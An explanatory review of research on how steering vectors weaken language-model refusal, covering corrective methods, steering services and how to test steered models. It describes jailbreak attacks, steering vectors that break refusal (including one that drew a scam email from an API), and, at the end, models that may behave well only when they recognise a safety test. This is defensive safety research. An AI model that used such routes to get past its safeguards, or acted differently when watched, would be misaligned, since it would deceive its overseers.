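Removing the standard refusal direction from a steering vector helps little, because overlap with that direction causes only part of the harm. Li and Kasneci therefore learn which direction to remove, starting with a random direction b of length 1 and improving it by training. They call the method CAST (Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering), but conditional steering has the same abbreviation, so "constrained ablation" is a clearer name.

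At every training step, they remove b from the steering vector v and stretch what remains to the original length:

v⊥ = v − (b·v) b

v* = v⊥ ‖v‖ / ‖v⊥‖

For example, the vector v = (3, 4) has length 5. If b = (0.6, −0.8), then b·v = 1.8 − 3.2 = −1.4. Subtracting −1.4 times b from v gives v⊥ = (3.84, 2.88), which has length 4.8. Multiplying by 5/4.8 restores the original length and gives the corrected vector, v* = (4, 3). This vector is at right angles to b, since 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, so adding it no longer moves an activation along b at the steered layer.

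Stretching also strengthens the remaining parts of the vector. The first entry grew from 3 to 4, so if it produced the intended trait, the corrected vector would produce more of that trait than the original did.

### Balancing refusal against the steering effect

Training needs a measure of refusal that responds to small changes in b. A judge's label doesn't, because it stays the same until an answer changes. Li and Kasneci instead compare how probable refusal words are in two versions of the model:

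D_R(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)], summed over the tokens s in R

R is a list of tokens that often appear in the model's own refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". It has 17 tokens for the Qwen models and 10 for Llama. The two versions give token s the probabilities p(s) and q(s).

Suppose "cannot" is the only token in R and has a probability of 0.8 without steering. If steering lowers this to 0.4, the divergence is 0.8 × log 2, or about 0.55. If steering raises it to 0.9, the divergence is about −0.09. Unlike an ordinary KL divergence, which covers all tokens, this one can be negative, so minimizing it favors vectors that make refusal more likely than it was without steering.

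The method uses three losses:

- The safety loss is D_R(unsteered‖corrected) on harmful prompts. It is positive if refusal words are less probable with the corrected vector than without steering.
- The effect loss is the ordinary KL divergence between the model with the corrected vector and the model with the original one, on prompts that bring out the trait. It is small if the two vectors have similar effects.
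- The false refusal loss is D_R(corrected‖unsteered) on harmless prompts. It is positive if the corrected vector makes refusal words more probable there.

The safety loss covers only the first four tokens of an answer, where refusals usually show. The effect loss covers 16, because a trait can take longer to appear. The aim is to

minimize L_safety, subject to L_effect ≤ εₑ and L_false ≤ 0

The limit εₑ is 0.005 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.003 for the two Qwen2.5 models. To enforce both limits, Li and Kasneci combine the losses into one quantity:

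L = L_safety + λₑ (L_effect − εₑ) + λ_f L_false

The multipliers λₑ and λ_f set the penalty for exceeding each limit. After every step that adjusts b to lower L, the method also updates the multipliers:

λₑ ← max(0, λₑ + η (L_effect − εₑ))

λ_f ← max(0, λ_f + η L_false)

For Qwen2.5-14B, η is 0.1 and λₑ starts at 0.35. If the effect loss is 0.013, it exceeds its limit by 0.01, so λₑ rises by 0.001. λₑ keeps rising until training brings the loss back within the limit, then falls, which leaves more room to improve safety. Developers therefore don't have to guess the right weights beforehand. The procedure doesn't guarantee that b is the best possible or that the final vector meets both limits exactly.

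The training data include 1,844 harmful prompts, either plain or in one of three jailbreak templates (prefix injection, refusal suppression and AIM). The harmless prompts are 1,000 requests from OR-Bench that sound dangerous but aren't. Correcting one vector took about 90 minutes on a single data-center GPU for the two smaller models and two hours on a newer GPU for Qwen2.5-14B.

### How much refusal came back

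Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on plain requests and six attacks. The table shows attack success rates (ASR) at a steering strength of 1. The mean covers all 21 combinations of trait and prompt type, and the worst case is the highest of the 21 rates.

| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
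|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mean | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Worst | 43.5% | 63.5% | 61.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mean | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Worst | 20.6% | 59.5% | 35.9% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mean | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worst | 4.7% | 51.2% | 51.4% | 8.3% |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid 13% of the average rise on Qwen2.5-7B, 15% on Llama and 45% on Qwen2.5-14B. Removing the learned direction undid 93% of the rise on Llama and more than 100% on both Qwen models.

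The correction also worked on attacks not used in training. Under AutoDAN at a steering strength of 1.5, for example, it cut the rise in Qwen2.5-14B's ASR from 47.7 percentage points to 1.4. The next table shows how much ASR changed from the unsteered rate with the corrected vectors, averaged over the three traits. The last three rows cover the attacks not used in training.

| Prompt type | Qwen2.5-7B, −1.5 | Qwen2.5-7B, +1.5 | Qwen2.5-14B, −1.5 | Qwen2.5-14B, +1.5 | Llama-3.1-8B, −1.5 | Llama-3.1-8B, +1.5 |
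|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.8 | −0.7 | +2.9 |
| Prefix injection | −10.1 | −5.2 | −2.0 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +4.6 |
| Refusal suppression | −25.2 | −12.5 | −14.3 | −2.9 | −3.0 | +1.9 |
| AIM | −30.6 | −14.9 | −20.2 | −9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | −30.3 | −16.0 | −15.3 | −0.3 | −1.0 | +4.4 |
| AutoDAN | −40.2 | −18.5 | −1.5 | +1.4 | 0.0 | +1.7 |
| PAIR | −3.6 | +0.3 | −2.8 | +2.4 | +0.1 | +3.2 |

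The largest average rise at any strength was 4.6 points, but the correction worked less well for one trait. On Llama, the corrected corrigibility vector at a strength of 1.5 still raised ASR by 5 to 12.5 points for every prompt type except AIM. The original vector had raised it by 28 to 52 points, so the correction removed most of the increase. Li and Kasneci trained the correction for this model at a strength of 0.5, and a developer who wants to steer at 1.5 might get a better result by training at that strength.

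Li and Kasneci also write that the corrected vectors made the models safer than they were without steering in more than two thirds of 108 test conditions. But their results cover 126 conditions (three models, six strengths and seven prompt types), and ASR fell in 71 of them, or 56%. When they added the vectors instead of subtracting them, ASR fell in only 21 of 63 conditions, and most of those 21 were on Qwen2.5-7B.

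### What the correction costs

A correction is useful only if the vector still produces the intended trait. GPT-4o scored answers from 0 to 10 for each trait, and Li and Kasneci divided the change in score with the corrected vector by the change with the original. This ratio averaged 105% for Qwen2.5-7B, 113% for Llama and 88% for Qwen2.5-14B. Values above 100% may come partly from the stretching step, which strengthens whatever remains after the removal.

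On Qwen2.5-14B, the corrected vectors kept only about 75% of the steering effect. A stricter limit on effect loss (a smaller εₑ) can preserve more. For example, the original power-seeking vector raised this model's trait score by 1.64 points and its mean attack success rate (ASR) by 9.85 percentage points. With εₑ at 0.001, the corrected vector raised the score by 1.52 points and lowered ASR by 2.74 percentage points. With εₑ at 0.01, it raised the score by only 0.65 points and lowered ASR by 4.00 percentage points. In this case, the stricter limit achieved most of the safety gain with little loss of the steering effect.

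The corrected vectors raised false refusals only slightly. On everyday Alpaca instructions, the rate was never more than half a percentage point higher than with the original vectors. On XSTest, the corrected vectors raised Llama's rate by as much as 4.2 points over the original vectors, but the rate was never more than 3.2 points above that of the unsteered model. In one false refusal, Llama would not explain how to leave a job when steered away from self-awareness with either the original or the corrected vector. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and instruction following mostly stayed within a few points of those with the original vectors, and the largest drop was 5.2 points.

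These costs stayed low because of the two limits. Li and Kasneci removed each limit in turn for the corrigibility vector on Llama. All changes are relative to the unsteered model:

| Version | ASR, points | Trait score | False refusals, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.35 | +1.68 | −1.80 |
| Both limits | +1.57 | +1.75 | −1.80 |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.21 | +1.50 | +13.20 |
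| No limit on lost effect | −0.67 | −1.34 | +9.80 |
| Neither limit | −0.70 | −4.15 | +50.43 |

Without either limit, the model refused about half of the harmless requests. Removing the limits added very little safety, because the attack success rate with both limits was already within 1.6 points of the unsteered rate.

### Is there a separate harmful part?

Li and Kasneci's results show that a vector with a similar effect and much less harm exists near the original steering vector. They conclude that each vector contains a harmful component that developers can separate from the useful one, but a less harmful vector could exist nearby even if the original didn't consist of two such parts.

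Removing a direction b from v and stretching the result back to v's length can produce any vector of that length less than 90 degrees from v. The result is a target vector t if b lies in the plane of v and t, at right angles to t, because removing b then leaves only the part of v along t. Training therefore searches half of all possible directions, and it is mainly the limit on the effect loss that keeps the result similar to the original vector. Without that limit, removing a component made Llama less corrigible than it was with no steering.

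For the same reason, the tests that removed more directions don't show that the harm lies along only one. On Qwen2.5-7B, removing one direction from the power-seeking vector lowered mean ASR to 6.8 points below the unsteered rate. Removing two lowered it to 8.7 points below but left less than half of the steering effect, and removing eight lowered it to 6.0 points below. In principle, removing eight directions can always work at least as well as removing one, because the other seven can be at right angles to v and remove nothing. The weaker results must come from training or chance variation.

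Removing part of the vector also does not easily explain the results for the two signs. If the original vector contained a part that weakened refusal when added and strengthened it when subtracted, removing that part should return the attack success rate (ASR) to its unsteered level in both cases. On Qwen2.5-7B, ASR instead fell well below that level for five of the seven prompt types, both when the corrected vector was added and when it was subtracted.

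The difference is clearest with AutoDAN. With the original vectors at a strength of 1.5, subtracting them changed the attack success rate (ASR) by −17.1 points and adding them changed it by +19.6. About 18 points of this effect reversed with the steering sign, and about 1 point didn't. With the corrected vectors, the changes were −40.2 and −18.5, so about 11 points reversed and 29 didn't. The correction reduced the part that simple removal should have eliminated, but it mainly added a large protective effect that didn't depend on the sign.

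The training objective may explain this. It averages the safety loss over a positive and a negative steering strength, which Li and Kasneci kept small so that the model's response would be nearly proportional to the strength. Any proportional effect on refusal cancels in that average because it reverses with the sign. Only the part that doesn't reverse remains, and since the loss can be negative, the training favors vectors that strengthen refusal with both signs.

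The protection may also depend partly on the form of the prompt. Most of the harmful training prompts used jailbreak templates and the harmless ones apparently did not, so the model could learn to refuse because of the template as well as the request. The false refusal tests wouldn't reveal this, because they contain ordinary questions. Putting harmless requests into the AIM template would be a simple check. The result would matter to developers whose users often ask for role-play.

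The best evidence that the vectors share a harmful component comes from a smaller test. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions they had learned for the three main traits and removed this average from a sycophancy vector on Qwen2.5-7B. The vector's effect on mean ASR fell from +10.6 to +4.7 points, although sycophancy had not been used in training. Removing a direction learned for sycophancy itself reduced the effect further, to −5.5 points. The learned directions for the three traits resembled each other, with cosines between 0.24 and 0.84. So the vectors seem to share part of what makes them harmful, but not enough for one correction to work fully for all of them.

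The extra tests covered vectors for sycophancy, preference for immediate reward, and concise answers, again only on Qwen2.5-7B. The corrected vectors lowered mean ASR to about 12 points below the unsteered rate and kept their intended effects. The conciseness result is encouraging because that vector has little to do with values or personality. The sycophancy vector had raised its trait score by only 0.05 out of 10 before it was corrected, so its result provides little evidence about whether a useful effect survives correction.

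A stronger test of the separability claim would apply the same training to random vectors, which have no useful effect to preserve. If the corrected random vectors also lowered the attack success rate far below the unsteered model's rate, the training would be adding protection as well as removing harm.

### Building the vector from harmful examples too

Xiong and colleagues also tried to build a compliance vector that avoids the damage. For this version, STEER-BIND, they took 50 harmless instructions with compliant answers and 50 harmful prompts with refusals, and extracted the main direction as before. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, the only model they tested.

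| Measure | Unsteered | Compliance vector | Safety-aware vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Harmful answers, plain requests | 4% | 36% | 5% |
| Harmful answers, CoP attack | 73% | 93% | 76% |

The safety-aware vector avoided nearly all of the harm on plain requests and most of it under attack. But a compliance vector is meant to reduce refusals of harmless prompts, and with this one the model refused only one fewer out of 100 than without steering. A vector that did nothing would have scored almost the same on every measure, so the test can't distinguish a safe vector from a weak one. A model with many false refusals, such as Gemma 7B in the same study, would be better for this test.

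Goyal and Daumé's results are another reason for caution. Steering vectors still made jailbreaks easier even when the examples used to build them included refusals of harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues describe their study as preliminary.

### Steering only some prompts

Another option is to keep the vector but not apply it to every prompt. Lee and colleagues developed conditional steering for this purpose in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024). It uses a condition vector c to decide when to apply the steering vector v. In simplified form:

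h′ = h + αv if the similarity between h and c is above θ; otherwise h′ = h

The developer chooses the threshold θ and can reverse the comparison so that steering applies below it. The method was designed to add refusal to harmful prompts without making the model refuse everything. To protect a model from a compliance or JSON vector, a developer would instead switch the vector off whenever a prompt looked harmful.

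None of the main studies of steering's side effects tested whether switching steering off for harmful requests preserves refusal. At best, this would restore the behavior of the unsteered model, which is often vulnerable to jailbreaks too. The method would also have to detect disguised harmful requests, whose activations can closely resemble those of harmless ones.

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* warns that the results depend heavily on settings such as the threshold. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) used conditional steering to add refusal to three models. The models resisted jailbreaks better but scored 0% on two sets of math problems. The researchers believe that the condition misclassified the problems as harmful prompts. They were testing a competitor to their own method, and other settings might have avoided the failure.

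### A correction that is zero for harmless prompts

AlphaSteer replaces the yes-or-no condition with a matrix Δ that computes a different steering vector for each activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction r for harmful ones. They first find the null space, the directions in which the activations of harmless prompts stay close to zero. A projection P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in those directions. They then fit a second matrix that maps the projected harmful activations to r.

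In two dimensions, suppose harmless prompts have activations such as (5, 0) and (8, 0), and a harmful prompt has (4, 3). P keeps only the second entry, so the harmless activations become (0, 0) and the harmful one becomes (0, 3). Any matrix maps (0, 0) to (0, 0), so harmless prompts stay unchanged, but a matrix can turn (0, 3) into r. In a real model, harmless activations extend at least slightly in most directions. Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest extents as zero, so the protection is approximate.

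The method was tested on 100 harmful questions under seven jailbreak attacks. The table shows the share of attacks that each model resisted and its accuracy on GSM8K math problems.

| Model | Resisted, unsteered | Resisted, conditional | Resisted, AlphaSteer | Math, unsteered | Math, conditional | Math, AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 80.6% | 91.9% | 81% | 0% | 84% |
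| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 67.3% | 97.3% | 96% | 0% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7% | 73.0% | 98.2% | 79% | 0% | 79% |

Adding r to every prompt stopped almost every attack, but it made Llama answer only 4% of the harmless questions in XSTest. With AlphaSteer, Llama answered 91.2% of them, compared with 92.4% without steering.

These results concern models with no other steering vector, so they show that AlphaSteer can add refusal, not that it can repair the damage from a trait or format vector. If a developer also adds such a vector, αv, at the same layer, the matrix Δ receives h + αv, and its output changes by αΔv. That extra term could cause false refusals or weaken the push toward r. Fitting Δ to activations that already include the other vector should avoid the problem, but this would need testing.

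### Training the model to withstand steering

A developer could also change the model instead of the vector. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* proposes adding a random disturbance to the activations at a vulnerable layer during training:

h ← h + δ

The model then learns to give its original response despite δ. After 20 training steps, the method averages the new weights with the original ones to limit any loss of other abilities. If this works, it could protect against many vectors at once, including ones that nobody has built yet.

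The paper tests safety with its own benchmark of disturbed activations and two benchmarks for mathematics and common sense. The training seems best suited to random vectors and similar disturbances. A contrastive vector can weaken refusal much more than a random vector of the same length, so a model that withstands random disturbances could still fail to refuse when steered toward compliance.

Further training can also make a model less resistant to steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had added a steering vector and what concept it represented. Qwen2.5-32B detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts that weren't in its training data, with no false alarms, but it resisted steering less than before the fine-tuning.

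On 100 harmful requests, the fine-tuned Qwen model complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original when steered toward compliance. Most of this gap existed before any steering, when the fine-tuned model complied with 23% of the requests and the original with 1%. Half of the training examples were ordinary instructions meant to preserve the model's general abilities, but they didn't preserve its refusals.

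Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the fine-tuning partly overwrote what the model had learned about refusing, and that detecting a vector doesn't cancel its effect on the answer. They trained the model only to report steering, not to behave normally despite it, so the result doesn't rule out the approach in *Probing the Robustness*. Still, a developer who retrains a model to handle steering should first check how often it refuses without a vector.

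## What does this mean for people who deploy or test steered models?

Anyone who deploys a steered model should test that exact configuration, because a good safety result for the unsteered model may not hold once a vector is added. A developer who uses one fixed vector can test it carefully, but a provider that lets customers choose their own vectors can't test every choice in advance.

### Who can steer

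A developer who applies one vector for all users keeps the most control. Users can only send text, as in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, so the main danger is that the developer weakens refusal by accident. For example, a developer might add a vector to improve formatting and give every user the steered model without noticing that refusal has weakened. But a single round of tests covers all users, and the developer can correct or remove the vector.

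Customers of a steering service can also weaken a model's refusal by accident, and a malicious customer can look for a vector that stops the model from refusing. Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent such an attack. Korznikov and colleagues built their attack vector using only the ability to steer the model and read its answers. The service therefore has to monitor the model's answers as well as the vectors customers use.

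Steering gives a malicious user of an open-weight model little that is new, because they can already remove refusal by fine-tuning the model or deleting its refusal direction. The risk is to people who download somebody else's vector in good faith. Goyal and Daumé chose to publish their code but not the settings that could weaken a deployed model. This makes careless copying less likely, but it wouldn't stop a determined person, since Goyal and Daumé used only 256 training examples to compute their vectors.

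### Public steering services in 2026

Several services let outsiders steer a model, including Neuronpedia, which interpretability researchers use. According to its guide, *Steering*, users can pick any feature on the site or upload their own vector, set the strength with a slider, and compare the steered answer with the normal one. The service allows 240 steering requests an hour. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) forbids illegal use and abuse of other users. Neither document mentions a filter for harmful features or answers, although the service may have one.

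Goodfire described stronger safeguards for Ember, its steering API. The company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behavior, and filtered both user inputs and model outputs. Safety researchers could ask for access to the removed features.

The first of these safeguards depends on a feature's apparent meaning, so it would not have caught "brand identity", the feature Korznikov and colleagues used to obtain a scam email from the company's API. A filter on answers is better suited to the problem because it can catch harmful text regardless of which vector produced it. But the scam email got through, so the filter either missed it or wasn't active for that request.

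Goodfire has deprecated that API and the demo interface, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. The company offers Silico, a platform where contract customers can upload and steer their own models. The *Silico Terms of Use* make the customer responsible for all uses and allow Goodfire to suspend access if a use creates a security, legal or operational risk. Goodfire provides the platform without a warranty, so a customer can't assume that anyone else has tested the steered model.

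Other services serve narrower groups or purposes:

- NDIF's *NNsight* offers researchers a free key for changing the internals of large open models that NDIF hosts, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1.
- Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* presents an interactive demonstration. A model steered toward expense management, for instance, compares changes in the weather to reimbursement cycles.
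- Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduces a model designed so that developers can strengthen or suppress individual concepts while it runs. Its makers also released Clarity, a platform based on the model, to invited users, as Plant and Guo (2026) announced in *Introducing Clarity*.

Guide Labs claims that steering concepts can replace thousands of safety training examples. If so, the model's safety behavior would depend partly on the concept settings, and a service would have to keep customers from changing them.

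Companies can offer steering for closed models too. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future* that Anthropic was giving interested developers access to a subset of the internal features of its Claude models. A limited set of features is easier to test, but this helps only if someone tests each feature's effect on refusal instead of judging the feature by its label.

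### Testing the whole configuration

Xiong and colleagues advise developers to treat a steering vector as a "patch" to the model's behavior. They recommend testing the model with and without the vector before release, and again whenever the vector, its layer or its strength changes.

In Neuronpedia, the strength value can set how much of the vector to add or, with a different method, how much to multiply the part of the activation that already lies along the vector. A separate option controls whether to steer special tokens. A developer should therefore record the model version, vector, layer, strength, steering method, steered tokens, system prompt and sampling settings together, and treat a change to any of them as a new release. Two vectors that passed separate tests also need a joint test, since their effects on refusal may add up.

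The developer then gives the steered and unsteered models the same four kinds of prompt:

1. Plain harmful requests.
2. Jailbreak prompts. Some should come from a fixed set, so that the models get identical wording. At least one attack should adapt to each model's answers, with the same number of attempts for both.
3. Harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous, to measure false refusals.
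4. Ordinary tasks, to check that the vector does its job and leaves other abilities intact.

Testing with plain requests alone would miss most of the damage in some models. The judge should label each answer harmful, safe or incoherent, so that testers don't count gibberish as safe.

It's worth testing steered models for more than refusal. Xiong and colleagues suspect that steering could also affect truthfulness, bias, privacy and how confident a model sounds. It might also lead a model to put a formatting rule above a safety policy. They didn't measure these effects, but a developer whose product handles personal data, for example, has good reason to measure the effect on privacy.

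Developers who try many vectors or strengths also need a second set of prompts for the final test. Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 SAE features on 100 harmful requests, and steering with 183 of the features did not make the model comply with any request. A developer who tried features until one passed would choose one of these 183, but its perfect score would partly reflect which requests were in the test. New requests would give a fairer estimate of how often steering with that feature makes the model comply.

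### How many requests are enough?

A test with no harmful answers can still leave a substantial risk. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model gives no harmful answers to 100 test requests, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is about 3%. A model that passed this test could still give up to about 300 harmful answers a month if users sent 10,000 similar requests. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 test requests with no harmful answers. The limit applies only to requests like those in the test, so it is of little use for judging types of harm or jailbreaks that the test left out.

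Comparing two models takes more requests. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance of noticing it) and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the usual approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 1% to 4%, this is 7.84 × 0.0483 / 0.0009, or about 420 requests for each model. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful requests, and even HarmBench's 400 text behaviors fall slightly short. The table gives some other cases:

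| Unsteered rate | Steered rate | Requests per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 4% | about 420 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 45% | 55% | about 390 |
| 45% | 73% | about 45 |

The last row uses the rates that Goyal and Daumé found for Llama-3.1-8B under jailbreak prompts, before and after steering with the usual contrastive vector. Detecting damage of that size takes a few dozen independent jailbreak prompts, while detecting a rise of one percentage point on plain requests takes thousands of requests. A developer with little time should therefore start with jailbreak prompts. By the same formula, detecting a rise in false refusals from 5% to 10% takes about 430 harmless requests.

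Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of requests needed. Suppose steering changes the answer from safe to harmful on 3% of requests and never does the reverse. Six such changes would be good evidence that steering has an effect, because without one, six changes would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. About 260 requests give an 80% chance of seeing at least six changes. If steering also makes some harmful answers safe, the test needs more requests, up to about 420 if the two models' results are unrelated. Neuronpedia returns both the steered and unsteered answers for every request, so even with its hourly limit, the larger test would take less than two hours.

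Reusing one request in many jailbreaks is less informative than the total suggests. Goyal and Daumé's 2,500 jailbreak prompts combine 100 requests with 25 prefixes, and a model that answers a request with one prefix is more likely to answer it with another. The number of independent prompts that would give about the same precision is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of prompts per request and ρ is the correlation between results for the same request. With m = 25 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the 2,500 prompts give about as much information as 430 independent ones. The effective number could be lower, because the prompts also share prefixes.

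The judge's mistakes matter most when harmful answers are rare. Suppose that 1% of 420 answers are harmful and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It would flag about 21 safe answers but only four harmful ones. A person can read all 25 flagged answers in less than an hour and remove most of this error. Reading a random sample of the answers labeled safe would also help estimate how many harmful ones the judge missed.

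### Screening vectors in advance

Korznikov and colleagues argue that it is impractical for a service to identify dangerous SAE feature vectors once and block them, because a feature that made a model comply with one harmful request often didn't work on another.

The amount of testing also grows very quickly. Testing 16,000 features on 420 requests each, at one strength, would produce about 6.7 million answers. If customers can combine two features, there are about 128 million pairs, and no service could test them all even at one strength.

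A short test can still reject bad vectors, but passing it doesn't show that a vector is safe. If a vector makes the model answer 4.6% of harmful requests, the average in the main experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, a test of 100 varied requests has a 99% chance of revealing at least one failure. At a rate of 1%, the chance falls to 63%. A service could use such a test to remove the worst features and use a filter to catch harmful answers produced with the rest.

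Developers can check trait vectors with even less computation. Li and colleagues found that a vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted its effect on jailbreaks in five of six models. A developer choosing among several versions of a trait vector can calculate these cosines before generating any answers and discard the versions that point most strongly away from refusal. Versions with a strongly positive cosine are also risky, because vectors that point toward refusal can make the model refuse harmless requests. If the developer plans to subtract the vector, both rules reverse.

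A cosine near zero is not evidence that a vector is safe. The most harmful SAE features had cosines close to zero, and trait vectors kept most of their effect after Li and colleagues removed the overlap. Cosines are useful for deciding which vectors to test first, but every vector needs the full test before release.

### Prompting and fine-tuning instead

Instead of steering a model, a developer can often get the same behavior by asking for it in the prompt or by fine-tuning. To compare the three methods fairly, researchers would adjust each until they all worked equally well, for example until each gave valid JSON 80% of the time, and then test refusal on the same prompts. Otherwise, a method could look safer just because it changed the model less.

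The persona study by Li, Yang and colleagues compared steering with prompting on Llama-3.1-8B, making the persona equally noticeable with both methods. Steering was far more dangerous on that model, but on three newer models, describing the persona in the prompt was more dangerous. Prompting is therefore not always safer, and developers should test new system prompts as well as steered models.

The evidence on fine-tuning is harder to compare with the evidence on steering. Cao and colleagues took vectors from models fine-tuned on insecure code and found that steering with them did more harm than the fine-tuning itself, but they applied the vectors at three times their natural strength. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal.

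Even training intended to strengthen refusal can weaken it. Xiong and colleagues cite work by Razin and colleagues (2025) on direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another. This training can raise the probability of the favored answer relative to the other while making both less probable. Suppose training lowers the probability of a refusal from 40% to 20% and that of a harmful answer from 20% to 5%. The refusal is now four times as probable as the harmful answer instead of twice, but the total probability of all other answers has risen from 40% to 75%, and some of those may be harmful.

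The usual argument for steering is convenience. Goodfire's *Feature steering for reliable and expressive AI engineering* notes that changing a feature is as easy as trying a new prompt and needs no training data, though it recommends fine-tuning when a model has to learn new facts. But if every new vector or strength needs hundreds of test requests, the safety test will take much longer than the change itself. Fine-tuning requires the same testing in addition to training.

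Prompting is the sensible method for most developers to try first. It needs no access to the model's activations, and Goyal and Daumé call it the most accessible and effective option for closed models. Li and colleagues cite research that questions whether steering has practical advantages over prompting. Steering makes more sense when prompting has failed to produce the desired behavior and the developer is able to test the result.

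### Safety tests that use steering

Researchers also steer models to look for hidden problems. Goodfire describes a collaboration with the company Haize Labs that used feature steering to find vulnerabilities. A harmful answer under steering shows that the model can produce it, but not that users could get it from the unsteered model, so testers should try to reproduce the failure without the steering vector.

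The problem is harder to notice when the vector is supposed to remove a source of error. For example, a laboratory might suspect that its model behaves well only because it recognizes a safety test. To check, the laboratory could subtract a vector that represents this recognition and measure whether the model behaves worse. Worse behavior may mean the suspicion is correct, but random vectors can also weaken refusal, so the steering itself may have caused part of the change.

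Testers can get a first estimate of how much misbehavior comes from general disturbance by adding random vectors of the same length at the same layer. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tests without steering, 12% with the recognition vector subtracted, and an average of 8% with random vectors. If general disturbance and the recognition vector's specific effect simply add up, disturbance could explain three of the seven added percentage points, and four would remain.

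One or two random vectors aren't enough for this comparison, because a single vector's effect can be far from the average. The SAE features that Korznikov and colleagues tested on Llama-3.1-8B had the same average effect as random vectors, but individual features broke refusal on anywhere from 0 to 35 of the 100 requests. With 19 random vectors, the recognition vector would have the largest effect of the 20 by chance only 5% of the time.

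Random vectors can't rule out every other cause, though, because they are almost always nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, whereas a contrastive vector can overlap with it. The recognition vector could easily overlap with it if the test prompts contain more harmful requests than the ordinary prompts, since the difference between them would then represent harmfulness as well as testing. Subtracting that vector could make the model represent harmful requests as harmless, and it would then misbehave whether or not it recognized the test.

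The laboratory can reduce this problem by using equally harmful requests in both sets of examples. It can also compare the result with those from contrastive vectors that represent unrelated concepts but have the same length and a similar cosine with the refusal direction.

The laboratory can also compare subtracting the vector with adding it. If recognition makes the model behave better, adding the vector should reduce misbehavior, whereas general disturbance should increase it with either sign. In the example, suppose adding the vector lowers misbehavior from 5% to 3%. The changes are +7 points for subtracting and −2 for adding. Half their difference, 4.5 points, is the effect that depends on the sign, and half their sum, 2.5 points, is the effect common to both signs. This calculation is less reliable when the starting rate is low, because misbehavior can't fall below zero. If the vector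 overlaps with refusal, the effect of that overlap would also reverse with the sign, so the laboratory would still need the contrastive controls.

The most direct check is to use the same vector on prompts that the model doesn't recognize as a test. A vector that only removes this recognition should have little effect on them. If it increases misbehavior as much on these prompts as on recognized tests, it is probably weakening the model's safety behavior in some other way.
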